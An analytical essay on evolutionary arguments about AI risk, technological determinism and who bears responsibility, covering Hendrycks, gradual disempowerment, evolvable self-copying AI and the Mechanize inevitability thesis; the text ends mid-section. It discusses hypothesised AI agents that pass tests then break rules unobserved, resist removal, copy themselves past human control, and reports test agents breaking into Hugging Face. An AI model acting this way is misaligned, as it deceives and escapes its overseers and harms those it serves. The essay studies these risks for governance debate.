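# Evolutionary accounts of AI risk, technological determinism and responsibility

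## What are the evolutionary accounts of AI risk, and what is technological determinism?

An evolutionary account of AI risk is an argument that variation, copying and unequal success among AI systems, or among the organisations that develop them, will favour traits that harm people, even if nobody intends the harm. Developers try different designs, customers and armed forces keep the ones that serve them best, and rivals copy what works. Over many rounds, the systems in use acquire whatever traits help them spread. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published the best-known version in 2023.

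Technological determinism, an older idea from the history and sociology of technology, is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Both this view and the evolutionary accounts of AI risk figure in a dispute over responsibility. If competition selects the outcome, the decisions of particular firms and governments may seem to matter little, and blaming anyone for them may seem pointless.

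### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts by observing that natural selection does not depend on genes. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions under which selection occurs in any population: the individuals differ in their traits (variation), later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects variation because a bank, an army and a private person want different things and will each adapt a general model to their own use, producing many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rather than a single dominant machine. Retention requires only that each version resemble the one before. Developers reuse architectures and datasets even when they train a model from scratch, and one agent can learn by imitating another.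 He defines fitness as how far a system propagates, and people adopt and imitate some systems more than others.

His example from outside biology is the web browser. Microsoft kept users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but people found it slow and insecure and moved to rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. So the conditions are not hard to satisfy, but the traits that spread in this case were speed and security, which users wanted.

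The mathematics leaves the same thing open. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness (how many successors it has), w̄ is average fitness, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its successors. The covariance term is zero if all individuals have the same trait value or the same fitness, so selection requires individuals to differ in both. The remaining term measures imperfect copying, and it can cancel the covariance term if successors do not resemble their predecessors.

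Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents are strict and follow the rule "never break the law", while the other half are lax and follow "do not get caught". In each round, users make 1.2 copies of a lax agent for every copy of a strict one. The lax agents are about 55 percent of the population after one round and about 86 percent after ten, so a modest advantage is enough for them to become a large majority. But the advantage is an assumption. The equation holds equally well if customers, courts or insurers make the strict agents spread faster, in which case the lax ones dwindle. The Lewontin conditions establish that selection takes place, but not which traits it favors.

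Hendrycks therefore needs two further premises. One is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, stronger than designers' efforts to make their systems safe. The other is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

The case for dominance rests on competition among corporations and militaries, which form the environment in which some AI systems spread and others disappear. In Hendrycks's story, firms hand tasks to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and more efficient than staff. After months without an error, managers drop human checks as a waste of time. Firms also give the agents open-ended goals instead of detailed instructions. Firms that hold back lose ground to those that don't. In the starker military version, commanders who estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of their autonomous systems, but a 100 percent chance of losing the war without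 them, may rationally choose to use them.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning, in which a network learns from data, produced far better and more versatile systems, but people cannot easily inspect their reasoning. This loss of transparency is real, but it is weaker evidence of the effects of competition than it seems, because a developer with no rivals would have had much the same reason to switch.

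In this argument, an agent is selfish if its behaviour propagates its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. Among AI systems, an agent that is free to break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that is not, so it will sometimes do better. Operators will more readily switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one their daily work depends on. An agent that only appears useful may win as many users as one that is useful.

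Cooperation can also evolve. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour do not carry over to relations between people and advanced AI. Reciprocity lasts while each side has something to offer, and people would have little to offer agents far more capable than themselves. Kin selection, which explains help between relatives who share genes, would lead AI systems to favour other AI systems. Group selection would favour cooperation with people only if mixed groups of people and machines outperformed groups of machines alone.

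A simpler objection is that people can select AI agents themselves, as breeders select animals. Hendrycks replies that an agent able to recognise a test can behave well until it has passed, and that a careful developer's agents may lose out to a careless rival's. The second reply assumes that safety costs developers more than it earns them, and that neither buyers nor regulators penalise carelessness. Hendrycks would presumably agree, since the remedies he proposes include regulation modelled on aviation.

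He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that, if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. His reasoning is mostly conceptual. He supports the premise about selfishness with animal analogies and hypothetical firms, and offers little measurement of which AI systems actually spread and why. His selecting environment also differs from a biological one because it includes corporations, which, unlike droughts and predators, make deliberate decisions.

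### Technological determinism

In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished two elements of the idea. Autonomy is the claim that technology develops to some degree independently of what people want. Social shaping is the claim that technology changes how people live. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an example of apparent autonomy in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the main ideas behind neural networks came early but had little effect until computing became cheap. If nobody had thought of them by then, someone soon would have, because any doctoral student could afford to experiment. On this view, individual researchers can bring a breakthrough forward or delay it only by a fairly short time.

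A person can accept one element and reject the other. The long, straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot, which was part of their purpose. Here technology shaped society, but it did not develop autonomously, because the authorities chose the design for political reasons.

Both elements come in degrees. In the hardest versions of determinism, technology advances by internal necessity, society adjusts, and human choice has no role. Softer versions leave people limited choices, such as whether to adopt a technology and what to use it for. In some versions, the amount of choice depends on timing. Historians use the term "technological momentum" when early investments make it expensive to change course later, as in American cities that spread out around the car and are now hard to adapt for pedestrians. Dafoe defends a version in which military and economic competition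 limits people's choices.

Few scholars call themselves technological determinists, though writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul did describe "the Machine" or "la technique" as a force that carries people along. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and found people with rival interests, competing designs and many dead ends. When Dafoe took up determinism as a doctoral student at Cornell, his department told him it was a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

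Dafoe then checked how specialists used the term. He took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on technology and society, 60 in all, and concluded that it is mainly a critic's term, used to dismiss certain kinds of theoretical and empirical claims. We can learn little from this sample about how engineers or the general public use the term. But specialists often use it as an accusation, and someone who applies it to Hendrycks has not yet said which element of determinism they attribute to him, or how hard a version.

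The accusation of determinism is also political. Taylor Dotson (2015), a scholar of science and technology, treats determinism's "antidemocratic slant" as something his field already recognises. The worry is presumably that citizens who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it.

Hendrycks's argument partly contains both elements. He argues that the traits of AI systems will depend less and less on what their designers intend, and that the systems will then displace people. But he attributes this process to competition between organisations, whereas a classical determinist would attribute it to a logic within the technology. It is therefore defensible, though a little loose, to call his argument determinist.

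### Likely, avoidable, inevitable

How hard a version of technological determinism someone holds depends on the kind of claim they make about the future, and these claims are easy to confuse. For example, an engineer might say that a corroded bridge will probably collapse, that it will collapse unless the council repairs it, or that it will collapse whatever anyone does.

Probabilities can express the differences exactly. Let H be the harmful outcome and *a* any course of action available to the people involved.

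| Statement | What it means |
|---|---|
| H is likely | P(H) is high |
| H will follow unless someone acts | P(H given that nobody acts) is close to 1, and P(H given *a*) is much lower for at least one *a* |
| H is inevitable | P(H given *a*) is close to 1 for every *a* |

Now suppose the bridge is certain to fall without repairs and certain to stand with them, and there is a 90 percent chance that the council does nothing. Collapse is then 90 percent likely but entirely avoidable. A forecaster can be very pessimistic about the bridge simply because they doubt the council will act. So a high probability of disaster from AI is not, by itself, evidence that disaster is inevitable.

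It also matters whose actions are in question. A resident with no money or tools can truthfully say that the bridge will fall whatever she does, but the council can't, because it could have the bridge repaired.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an inevitability claim in the full sense. They write that agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created", because such agents will be far more useful than tools that merely assist. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up devoted to automating work, so they have a commercial interest in the future they describe. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. That may well be right for one small company, but it does not follow that the governments of the large economies, acting together, have no other choice. To reach that stronger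 conclusion, they add that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least to a first approximation.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this reasoning "completely denies agency". He conceded that humanity coordinates badly at present, but argued that its capacity to act deliberately on a large scale could grow, and that a civilisation with this capacity could choose which technologies to pursue. Kulveit is right that poor coordination today does not prove that coordination will always be poor, but his objection does not show that it will improve soon enough.

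Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard disputes of this kind as fundamentally philosophical. They examined the debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would transform society. They think the parties disagree more about the history and future of technological change than about the technologies themselves. If so, better measurements of AI systems will not get the two sides to agree. That is plausible for sweeping claims about the course of civilisation, but less so for a claim that some harm will follow unless a government takes a particular step, because evidence about what such steps have achieved is directly relevant.

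### Three kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" also needs care, because it can mean three different things. Suppose a van leaks oil onto a shared driveway and a neighbour slips on it. The driver bears causal responsibility, since the neighbour would not have fallen without her van. But she had paid a garage to replace a seal the day before, and the mechanic left out a bolt. He bears backward-looking responsibility, which means he can be blamed for what happened and perhaps sued for damages. The building's caretaker neither caused the fall nor did anything wrong, but it is his job to spread sand before someone else slips. He bears forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help change what will happen.

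An evolutionary account is primarily an account of causes. If the mechanic hurried because a cheaper garage had opened down the road, that may explain the missing bolt. It doesn't settle whether he is excused or who should now deal with the driveway.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether the constructivists had lost patience with people who adopt harmful technologies and then say competition left them no choice. Dafoe said that critics now make the same complaint about talk of artificial general intelligence. They say that describing it as simply on its way "deprives citizens of agency" to imagine something else. Dafoe argued in response that people who want to change the course of events need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will spend their effort where the system cancels it out.

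Critics of evolutionary accounts argue that describing AI development as natural selection makes the outcome seem inevitable and draws attention away from the firms and governments whose decisions produce it. Defenders reply that the description identifies a pressure that any actor in the same position would face, and that replacing or blaming the current actors would not change that pressure.

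## Do these accounts say that the outcome cannot be avoided?

They mostly do not. The main evolutionary accounts of AI risk describe a disaster that their writers think people can still prevent. But each contains sentences that make the disaster sound inevitable when read alone, and critics have some reason to quote them. The clearest claim that the outcome is inevitable comes from Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, who expect it to be good and use evolution only as an analogy.

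### Hendrycks

In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks predicts without hedging that companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI "will simply be outcompeted", and that after the early stages "we humans will have little control over shaping AI".

But both sentences come from a story about the future. Hendrycks tells two stories, a happy one in which a single trustworthy developer dominates the market, and a dark one in which many firms and states compete. He calls the dark story the "realistic" one but shortly afterwards introduces it as "speculative" and "far from certain", so a reader could reasonably be unsure how much he believes it.

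Elsewhere he is more cautious, writing that natural selection "may be" a dominant force and that the most influential agents will "likely" be selfish. He also writes that coordination on an unprecedented scale "could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection". He recommends designing the motivations of AI agents carefully, limiting what the agents can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. He considers these steps, or others that solve the same problems, necessary for a good outcome. He would have no reason to recommend them if he thought the outcome was already fixed.

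Whether competitive pressure can be resisted also depends on who is resisting. Suppose ten delivery firms use AI to plan their routes, and one of them pays staff to check every plan. Its prices are 5 percent higher, so it loses its customers to the other nine. If a law required all ten to make the checks, their costs would rise together and none could undercut the others by skipping them, at least while no foreign firm could enter the market. The phrase "will simply be outcompeted" could therefore be true of every firm acting alone, even if the government has an effective remedy.

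Two months after the paper, Hendrycks made the case to a wider public in a TIME magazine article, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). He is even blunter there than in the paper, writing that companies that resist "don't stand a chance". As in the paper, he is telling a story, this time about a chief executive who gives an AI assistant more and more authority. By the end he writes that natural selection may have more influence over the future than people do, but that "as of now, we are still in command". He asks governments to regulate before something goes wrong and to fund safety research.

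The article closes with a warning that once people hand over control, they "won't get it back". This means that the loss would be irreversible, not that it is inevitable. In the terms of the earlier table, Hendrycks thinks that some available action would make the harm much less probable today, but that no action would after the handover.

A few of his sentences cannot be defended this way. In the paper he says, outside any story, that if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. In TIME he states as a present fact that social media platforms which refuse addictive methods "are simply outcompeted", but he gives no figures. Critics who say that Hendrycks sometimes treats competition as irresistible would find better evidence in these passages than in the more dramatic ones from the stories.

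### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. People influence the economy, the culture and the state partly through deliberate means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without their work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and voting and consumer choice may give people less influence too.

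Competition drives the process, much as it does in Hendrycks's argument, and this account also has a sentence that makes the outcome sound unavoidable: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced".

The main thesis is much weaker than that sentence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual progress in AI poses a "substantial risk" of disempowerment and that the process "could" become a catastrophe, which does not mean that it is likely to. They propose ways to measure how much influence people are losing, limit the influence of AI systems and strengthen that of people, and they conclude that "we can navigate this risk".

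Later the same year, Jan Kulveit, the first-named author, attacked the Mechanize essay for denying human agency, so it would be strange to attribute that view to him.

A better criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, explicitly or not, that progress in AI continues without interruption. This is a fair point, because progress depends on chips, electricity, investment and legal permission, and people make decisions about all of these. An argument that treats progress as given has a determinist premise even if its conclusion is not determinist. The full claim would then be that people will lose influence if AI keeps improving and they respond badly, but the first condition has had much less attention than the second.

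### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI* contains the most biology of these accounts. It was published in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and they write that such systems "may soon emerge".

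These accounts distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems get copied, as a farmer decides which cows to breed. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and nobody chooses which of them spread. Researchers have watched the second kind of evolution on a small scale in Tierra, a simulated world where programs replicate and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

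In a press release about the paper, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels says he and his co-authors find it "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution. This is a prediction about engineering methods, and a fairly safe one, because engineers already use evolutionary methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a system of coding agents that produce modified versions of themselves, and an agent's performance on programming tests largely determines whether it has successors.

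In the same release, Szathmáry warns that "if we fail to act, we may witness" a new major transition in evolution, a term biologists use for a handful of events in the history of life. In this one, AI would replace people or at least dominate them. His warning is both conditional ("if") and tentative ("may"). Some of this caution is missing from TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, whose headline put the risk to humanity and the word "inevitable" side by side.

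As a remedy, the three propose that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favours the systems that can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If only perfect control is enough, the disaster is avoidable in theory but close to unavoidable in practice, since nobody has ever had perfect control over the copying of software.

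Under the mechanism these accounts describe, control can work without being perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each runaway system makes two copies of itself before it stops working, and that defenders destroy 99 percent of the copies. Each system then leaves 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successors, and the strain soon dies out. A variant that is harder to detect loses only 40 percent of its copies, so it leaves 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 successors and spreads, which is the effect that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. If defenders then improve their methods and destroy 60 percent of the variant's copies, it leaves 0.8 successors and dies out too. Defenders therefore have to keep every variant below an average of one successor per system. That is very hard if new variants keep appearing, and perhaps impossible if they appear faster than defenders can respond. Whether defenders can keep up is an open empirical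 question.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry expects a contest of roughly this kind. He notes that people have been fighting computer viruses for decades, including some built to alter their own code, and that neither side has won for good. He also notes that the PNAS paper, unlike Hendrycks, does not claim that AI systems already undergo Darwinian evolution. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, he argues, people still set the tests and so still do the breeding. Boudry would probably ban self-replicating agents in the wild too, but he disputes how close anyone is to producing them.

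Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions, and that their abilities are improving fast. They concede that there is no consensus on how large the threat is. Their case rests on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They do use the word "inevitably", but about testing. They argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They finish by stressing that the catastrophe has not happened yet and asking whether to wait for it or act.

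Others also read the paper as a call for regulation. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems and ask for measurable thresholds. They argue that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to justify controls. Such thresholds would be useless if nothing could stop the process.

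The table classifies the main statements. It has one more category than the earlier table because several of these statements are only claims that something could happen.

| Who | Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | The most influential AI agents will "likely" be selfish | Likely |
| Hendrycks | Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted" | Conditional: true while rivals do not hold back too |
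| Hendrycks, in TIME | People who hand over control "won't get it back" | Conditional: avoidable until the handover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Those who resist "will eventually be displaced" | Conditional: true while others give way to the pressure |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual progress poses a "substantial risk" of disempowerment | Possible, with no probability given |
| Steels | AI development will tap into the power of evolution | Inevitable, but about a method |
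| Szathmáry | Evolving AI may replace or dominate people "if we fail to act" | Conditional, and only possible even then |
| Barnett and colleagues | Agents that fully replace workers "will inevitably be created" | Inevitable |

### One prediction, opposite advice

For more than 160 years, writers have predicted that machines will succeed people, and they have drawn very different lessons from that prediction. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines, bred by people, were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that their supremacy was only a question of time. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler liked to tease his readers, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant the prediction or the proposal. But they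 contradict each other, because machine supremacy was not certain if destroying the machines would prevent it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar prediction in *Mind Children* (1988) and was content with it. He thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children, who would eventually go their own way while humanity, like an elderly parent, faded away.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), makes the argument more explicitly. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and in later interviews, he said that the transfer of power to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable and that humanity should prepare for it rather than resist it. He reasons that no government or organisation speaks for the whole world, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human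 level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to acquire resources and power. The first premise is close to Hendrycks's worry that firms and states will fail to coordinate, though Hendrycks treats this failure as a problem for governments to solve and Sutton treats it as permanent.

Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, borrow a theory from physics that matter driven by a source of energy tends to organise itself into forms that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They regard life, markets and AI as later stages of this tendency, and conclude that people should speed it up. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't support that conclusion. The laws of thermodynamics are compatible with nearly every future under debate, including one in which governments ban advanced AI. And the existence of a natural tendency is not a reason to promote it,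 just as the tendency of infections to spread is not a reason for doctors to help them.

Writers who give evolutionary accounts of machines can still want different responses. Butler used his to call for a fight against the machines, Moravec to reconcile people to losing to them, and Hendrycks to argue for regulation.

### The case that the future is already written

In the Mechanize essay of October 2025, Barnett and colleagues argue for inevitability more carefully than Sutton or the accelerationists do. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it now decides.

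One part of the case is the physical constraint that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one tends to follow quickly, and often more than one person makes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. British and German engineers built jet engines separately in the late 1930s. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and professional armies. The essay applies this pattern to AI. It estimates from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

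The other part of the argument is economic, that a country that refuses a very useful technology falls behind those that adopt it, so refusals do not last. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but they put this down to the availability of coal, oil and gas. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute.

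They think full automation will be similarly hard to refuse. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect machines to be able to do any task eventually, so they apply this reasoning to virtually every job and treat only the timing of full automation as open. They would like it to come soon because they expect new medicines and great wealth, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job.

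The essay mentions evolution only once, to point out that vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus evolved similar eyes independently. It does not discuss selection among AI systems or which traits it would favour. Refuting the essay would therefore not refute Hendrycks's argument, or vice versa.

The independent discoveries are good evidence for a more modest conclusion, Dafoe's point about individual researchers. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, thanks to Héroult. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so we can learn little from the case about what would happen if the major governments jointly tried to prevent something.

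The failed bans are more relevant, because in those cases someone did try to stop a technology. But in each case, one state or a few tried to hold back a technology that people elsewhere remained free to use, so the bans show that it is hard to stop a technology alone. The nuclear example can also be used to argue against inevitability, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could presumably have built them long ago, but live without them under treaties and American protection.

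### Three replies to Mechanize

Kulveit objected that humanity could learn to act more deliberately, and in the discussion that followed also pointed to a comment Barnett had written in 2023. In it Barnett described people gradually ceding power to AI, called this outcome "very bad", and put its chance at no more than 50 percent. His biggest reason for hope was that people could use AI to foresee the danger and look for ways to reduce it. Barnett replied that his views had changed, though by less than the comment suggested. He objects to AI systems taking power by force, and much less to people transferring it to them through law and trade. The earlier comment does not refute the later essay, but the essay gives no reason why the remedy he once had in mind would fail.

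In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied with counterexamples. He named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals, but Drago answers that a person can push a cart, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for many centuries. These cases are evidence against a fixed sequence of inventions, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about competition, because the Aztecs had no rival with wagons until the Spanish arrived.

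Drago's stronger example is renewable energy. When solar and wind power could not compete with coal, governments subsidised them and engineers improved them until they could. Barnett and colleagues might reply that energy is the field where they allow for choice, because it has substitutes, but governments deliberately helped to create this substitute. If a technology is easier to restrain when it has alternatives, and people can invest in alternatives, then they have some control over which technologies they can later refuse. Drago wants the same for AI, in the form of tools that keep human workers competitive. It is uncertain whether such tools could keep up with full automation for long, and he shows only that the attempt is worth making.

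Drago also charges that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable, because any technology that people did hold back can be said afterwards not to have offered a decisive advantage. He is partly right, since the essay gives no measure of a "decisive" advantage that someone could apply before knowing the result. But its treatment of human cloning is less arbitrary than his charge suggests. The essay says that cloning would take decades to benefit a country, and a child does take about two decades to grow up, whether or not anyone bans cloning. A fair test would be to list in advance technologies that offer quick and large advantages, and then see whether governments stopped any of them.

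The third reply, in Keller's *Water Above the Ocean*, comes from a determinist who believes that a society's technology and economy largely shape its politics. Rice farming, for example, requires shared irrigation and encourages collective organisation, while wheat suits family farms. Keller has a similar worry about AI, that governments which no longer need their citizens' labour may stop treating them well.

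But Keller thinks that Mechanize misuses its own metaphor. Plenty of water stays above the valley floor in clouds, mountain lakes and glaciers, some of which have been frozen for a very long time. The Amish have kept much of modern technology at a distance, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. Most of these are delays, and Keller grants that people may be unable to stop the general movement.

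Keller's better argument is that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. It would be absurd to say that only the timing was open. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues could be right that full automation will come and still have said very little about who will control it, how much warning people will have, or how many will be harmed on the way. Keller adds that people who hurry the process along should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

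### Where the charge of determinism fits

The Mechanize essay is technologically determinist in nearly the hardest sense, since it argues that humanity can choose the speed of change and little else. The label also fits Sutton and the accelerationists. These writers generally welcome the future they call unavoidable, so a critic of the belief in inevitability should start with them rather than with those warning of disaster.

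The charge of determinism is partly right about Hendrycks. He holds a soft version of determinism, in which competition overrides the intentions of firms and states that act separately, but he does not think the outcome is fixed for all of them together. A few of his sentences go further than his argument allows. The charge is mistaken about Kulveit and colleagues, apart from their assumption of steady progress, and about the PNAS paper, apart from its demand for perfect control.

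Hendrycks and the PNAS paper nevertheless set demanding conditions for avoiding disaster, either worldwide coordination or complete control over copying. A reader who thinks governments will never meet these conditions may conclude that disaster will come anyway, but that conclusion would depend on the reader's opinion of governments rather than on natural selection.

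## How might evolutionary language hide the people who decide?

A writer can believe that a disaster is preventable and still describe it so that readers cannot tell who could prevent it. This part of the critics' complaint does not depend on whether the evolutionary accounts claim that disaster is inevitable. A writer may leave out who made a decision, write as if "technology" or "AI" made it, or treat one organisation's decision as part of the environment in which another had to survive.

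### Sentences with nobody in them

Agentless wording reports a decision, or its effect, without naming who decided. The simplest form is the passive. In Hendrycks's story about firms that hand their work to AI, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Somebody would have to remove it, presumably a manager whose superiors approved of the saving. Nouns can also hide who decides, as when he writes of "the transfer of power" without saying who transfers it. So can verbs like "spread" and "perish", which he applies to AI designs. They sound complete without a human subject, although for now a design spreads mostly because people install it.

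Hendrycks sometimes says who acts. A few lines from those phrases, he writes that "some less responsible corporations" weaken the rules their agents follow. The sentences that don't say who acts look more like a habit than a strategy, and most people who write about large social changes have the same habit.

Leaving out the decider is not always a fault. If a thousand people drive to work at half past eight and the road jams, "traffic built up" is accurate, because nobody decided that there should be a jam. One test is to try rewriting the sentence with the decider as its subject. "Oversight will be removed" becomes "managers will stop checking", which is just as true and shows the reader whom to question. Nobody can rewrite "traffic built up" in that way without inventing a culprit. Evolutionary explanations work best for outcomes like the traffic jam, and the complaint that they hide deciders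 is fair only where someone made the decision.

### Technology as the subject

The historian Leo Marx thought that the word "technology" encouraged people to overlook who makes the decisions. "Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept" (1997) notes that the word became common in its present sense only in the twentieth century. Earlier writers spoke of "the mechanic arts" or of particular machines. They lacked a word for something like a railway, which consisted of locomotives and track but also of companies, investors and trained staff. "Technology" filled that gap, but it mostly makes people think of the hardware. They then say that technology is changing how we live, which leaves out the companies and investors. "AI" has at least as flexible a meaning, since it can refer to a piece of software, a product or an entire industry.

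David Noble, another historian, studied a case in which the machines could easily have been different. After the Second World War, American engineers had two promising ways to automate the cutting of metal parts. In one, called record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. In the other, numerical control, office staff programmed the machine from drawings. Industry adopted numerical control, but Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that technical merit did not decide the choice. The US Air Force paid for much of the development, and managers liked a method that took control of the work away from machinists.

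Noble also attacked the popular, Darwinian-style belief that the technologies we have are those that survived impartial tests by engineers, accountants and the market. His case has a weakness, since numerical control could produce complicated aircraft parts that a machinist could hardly cut by hand. But someone who reads only that numerical control "replaced" its rival would have no reason to suspect that the air force was involved.

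The political theorist Langdon Winner had more sympathy for the feeling that technology is out of control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that people often adjust their aims to suit the systems they already have. His essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. The machine was expensive and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

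Winner blamed this on a long-standing pattern in which public research and the profits of large growers reinforced each other, not on a plot. His account does not give a critic a clear culprit, but it does not much help a determinist either. The university chose what to research and the growers chose what to buy, so there were people to argue with at each stage, even though none of them had chosen the final result.

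Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, applies this kind of criticism to AI, arguing that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and use them. He bases this partly on the premise that the systems have no agency and only carry out purposes that people have set. That premise has become harder to defend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* took the break-in as evidence that an AI system can act against people's intentions without malice.

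Rehak's conclusion holds even without the premise. A dog's owner can still be at fault for leaving the gate open, even if the dog bites on its own initiative. "AI agents attacked Hugging Face" and "OpenAI tested its agents behind a barrier that failed" are both true, but only the second names someone who can be held accountable.

### One firm's decision, another firm's environment

Suppose a landlord doubles the rent on a street of cafés and half of them close. The landlord chose the new rent, but to the café owners it was a fact about their surroundings, like the weather. A study of which cafés survived in a high-rent environment could be accurate in every detail without mentioning the landlord.

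The word "environment" can include a firm's rivals, customers and regulators, just as it includes the foxes around a rabbit. But people, unlike foxes, can explain their conduct and agree to new rules.

The mathematics of selection also leaves him out. In the Price equation, everything that helps or hinders a variant goes into a single number, its fitness *w*. In the earlier example, lax AI agents gained 1.2 copies for every copy of a strict one. Suppose that there are ten customers and that each orders 10 copies of the strict agent, 100 in all. There are many ways to reach 120 copies of the lax one:

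| | Orders for the lax agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All customers mildly prefer it | 10 customers × 12 copies | 120 |
| One customer strongly prefers it | 9 customers × 10 copies, plus 1 × 30 | 120 |

The lax agent has the same fitness in both cases and spreads equally fast in that round. But in the first case the pressure comes from the whole market, while in the second it comes from one buyer, perhaps a ministry, and would vanish if that buyer changed its mind. The equation leaves out where the pressure comes from, which people need to know to decide whom to persuade, regulate or blame.

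### The browser wars, told twice

In a paragraph on the history of web browsers, Hendrycks describes browsers developing features, adapting and going extinct. Microsoft appears mainly through its monopoly, which gave Internet Explorer an "environmental advantage".

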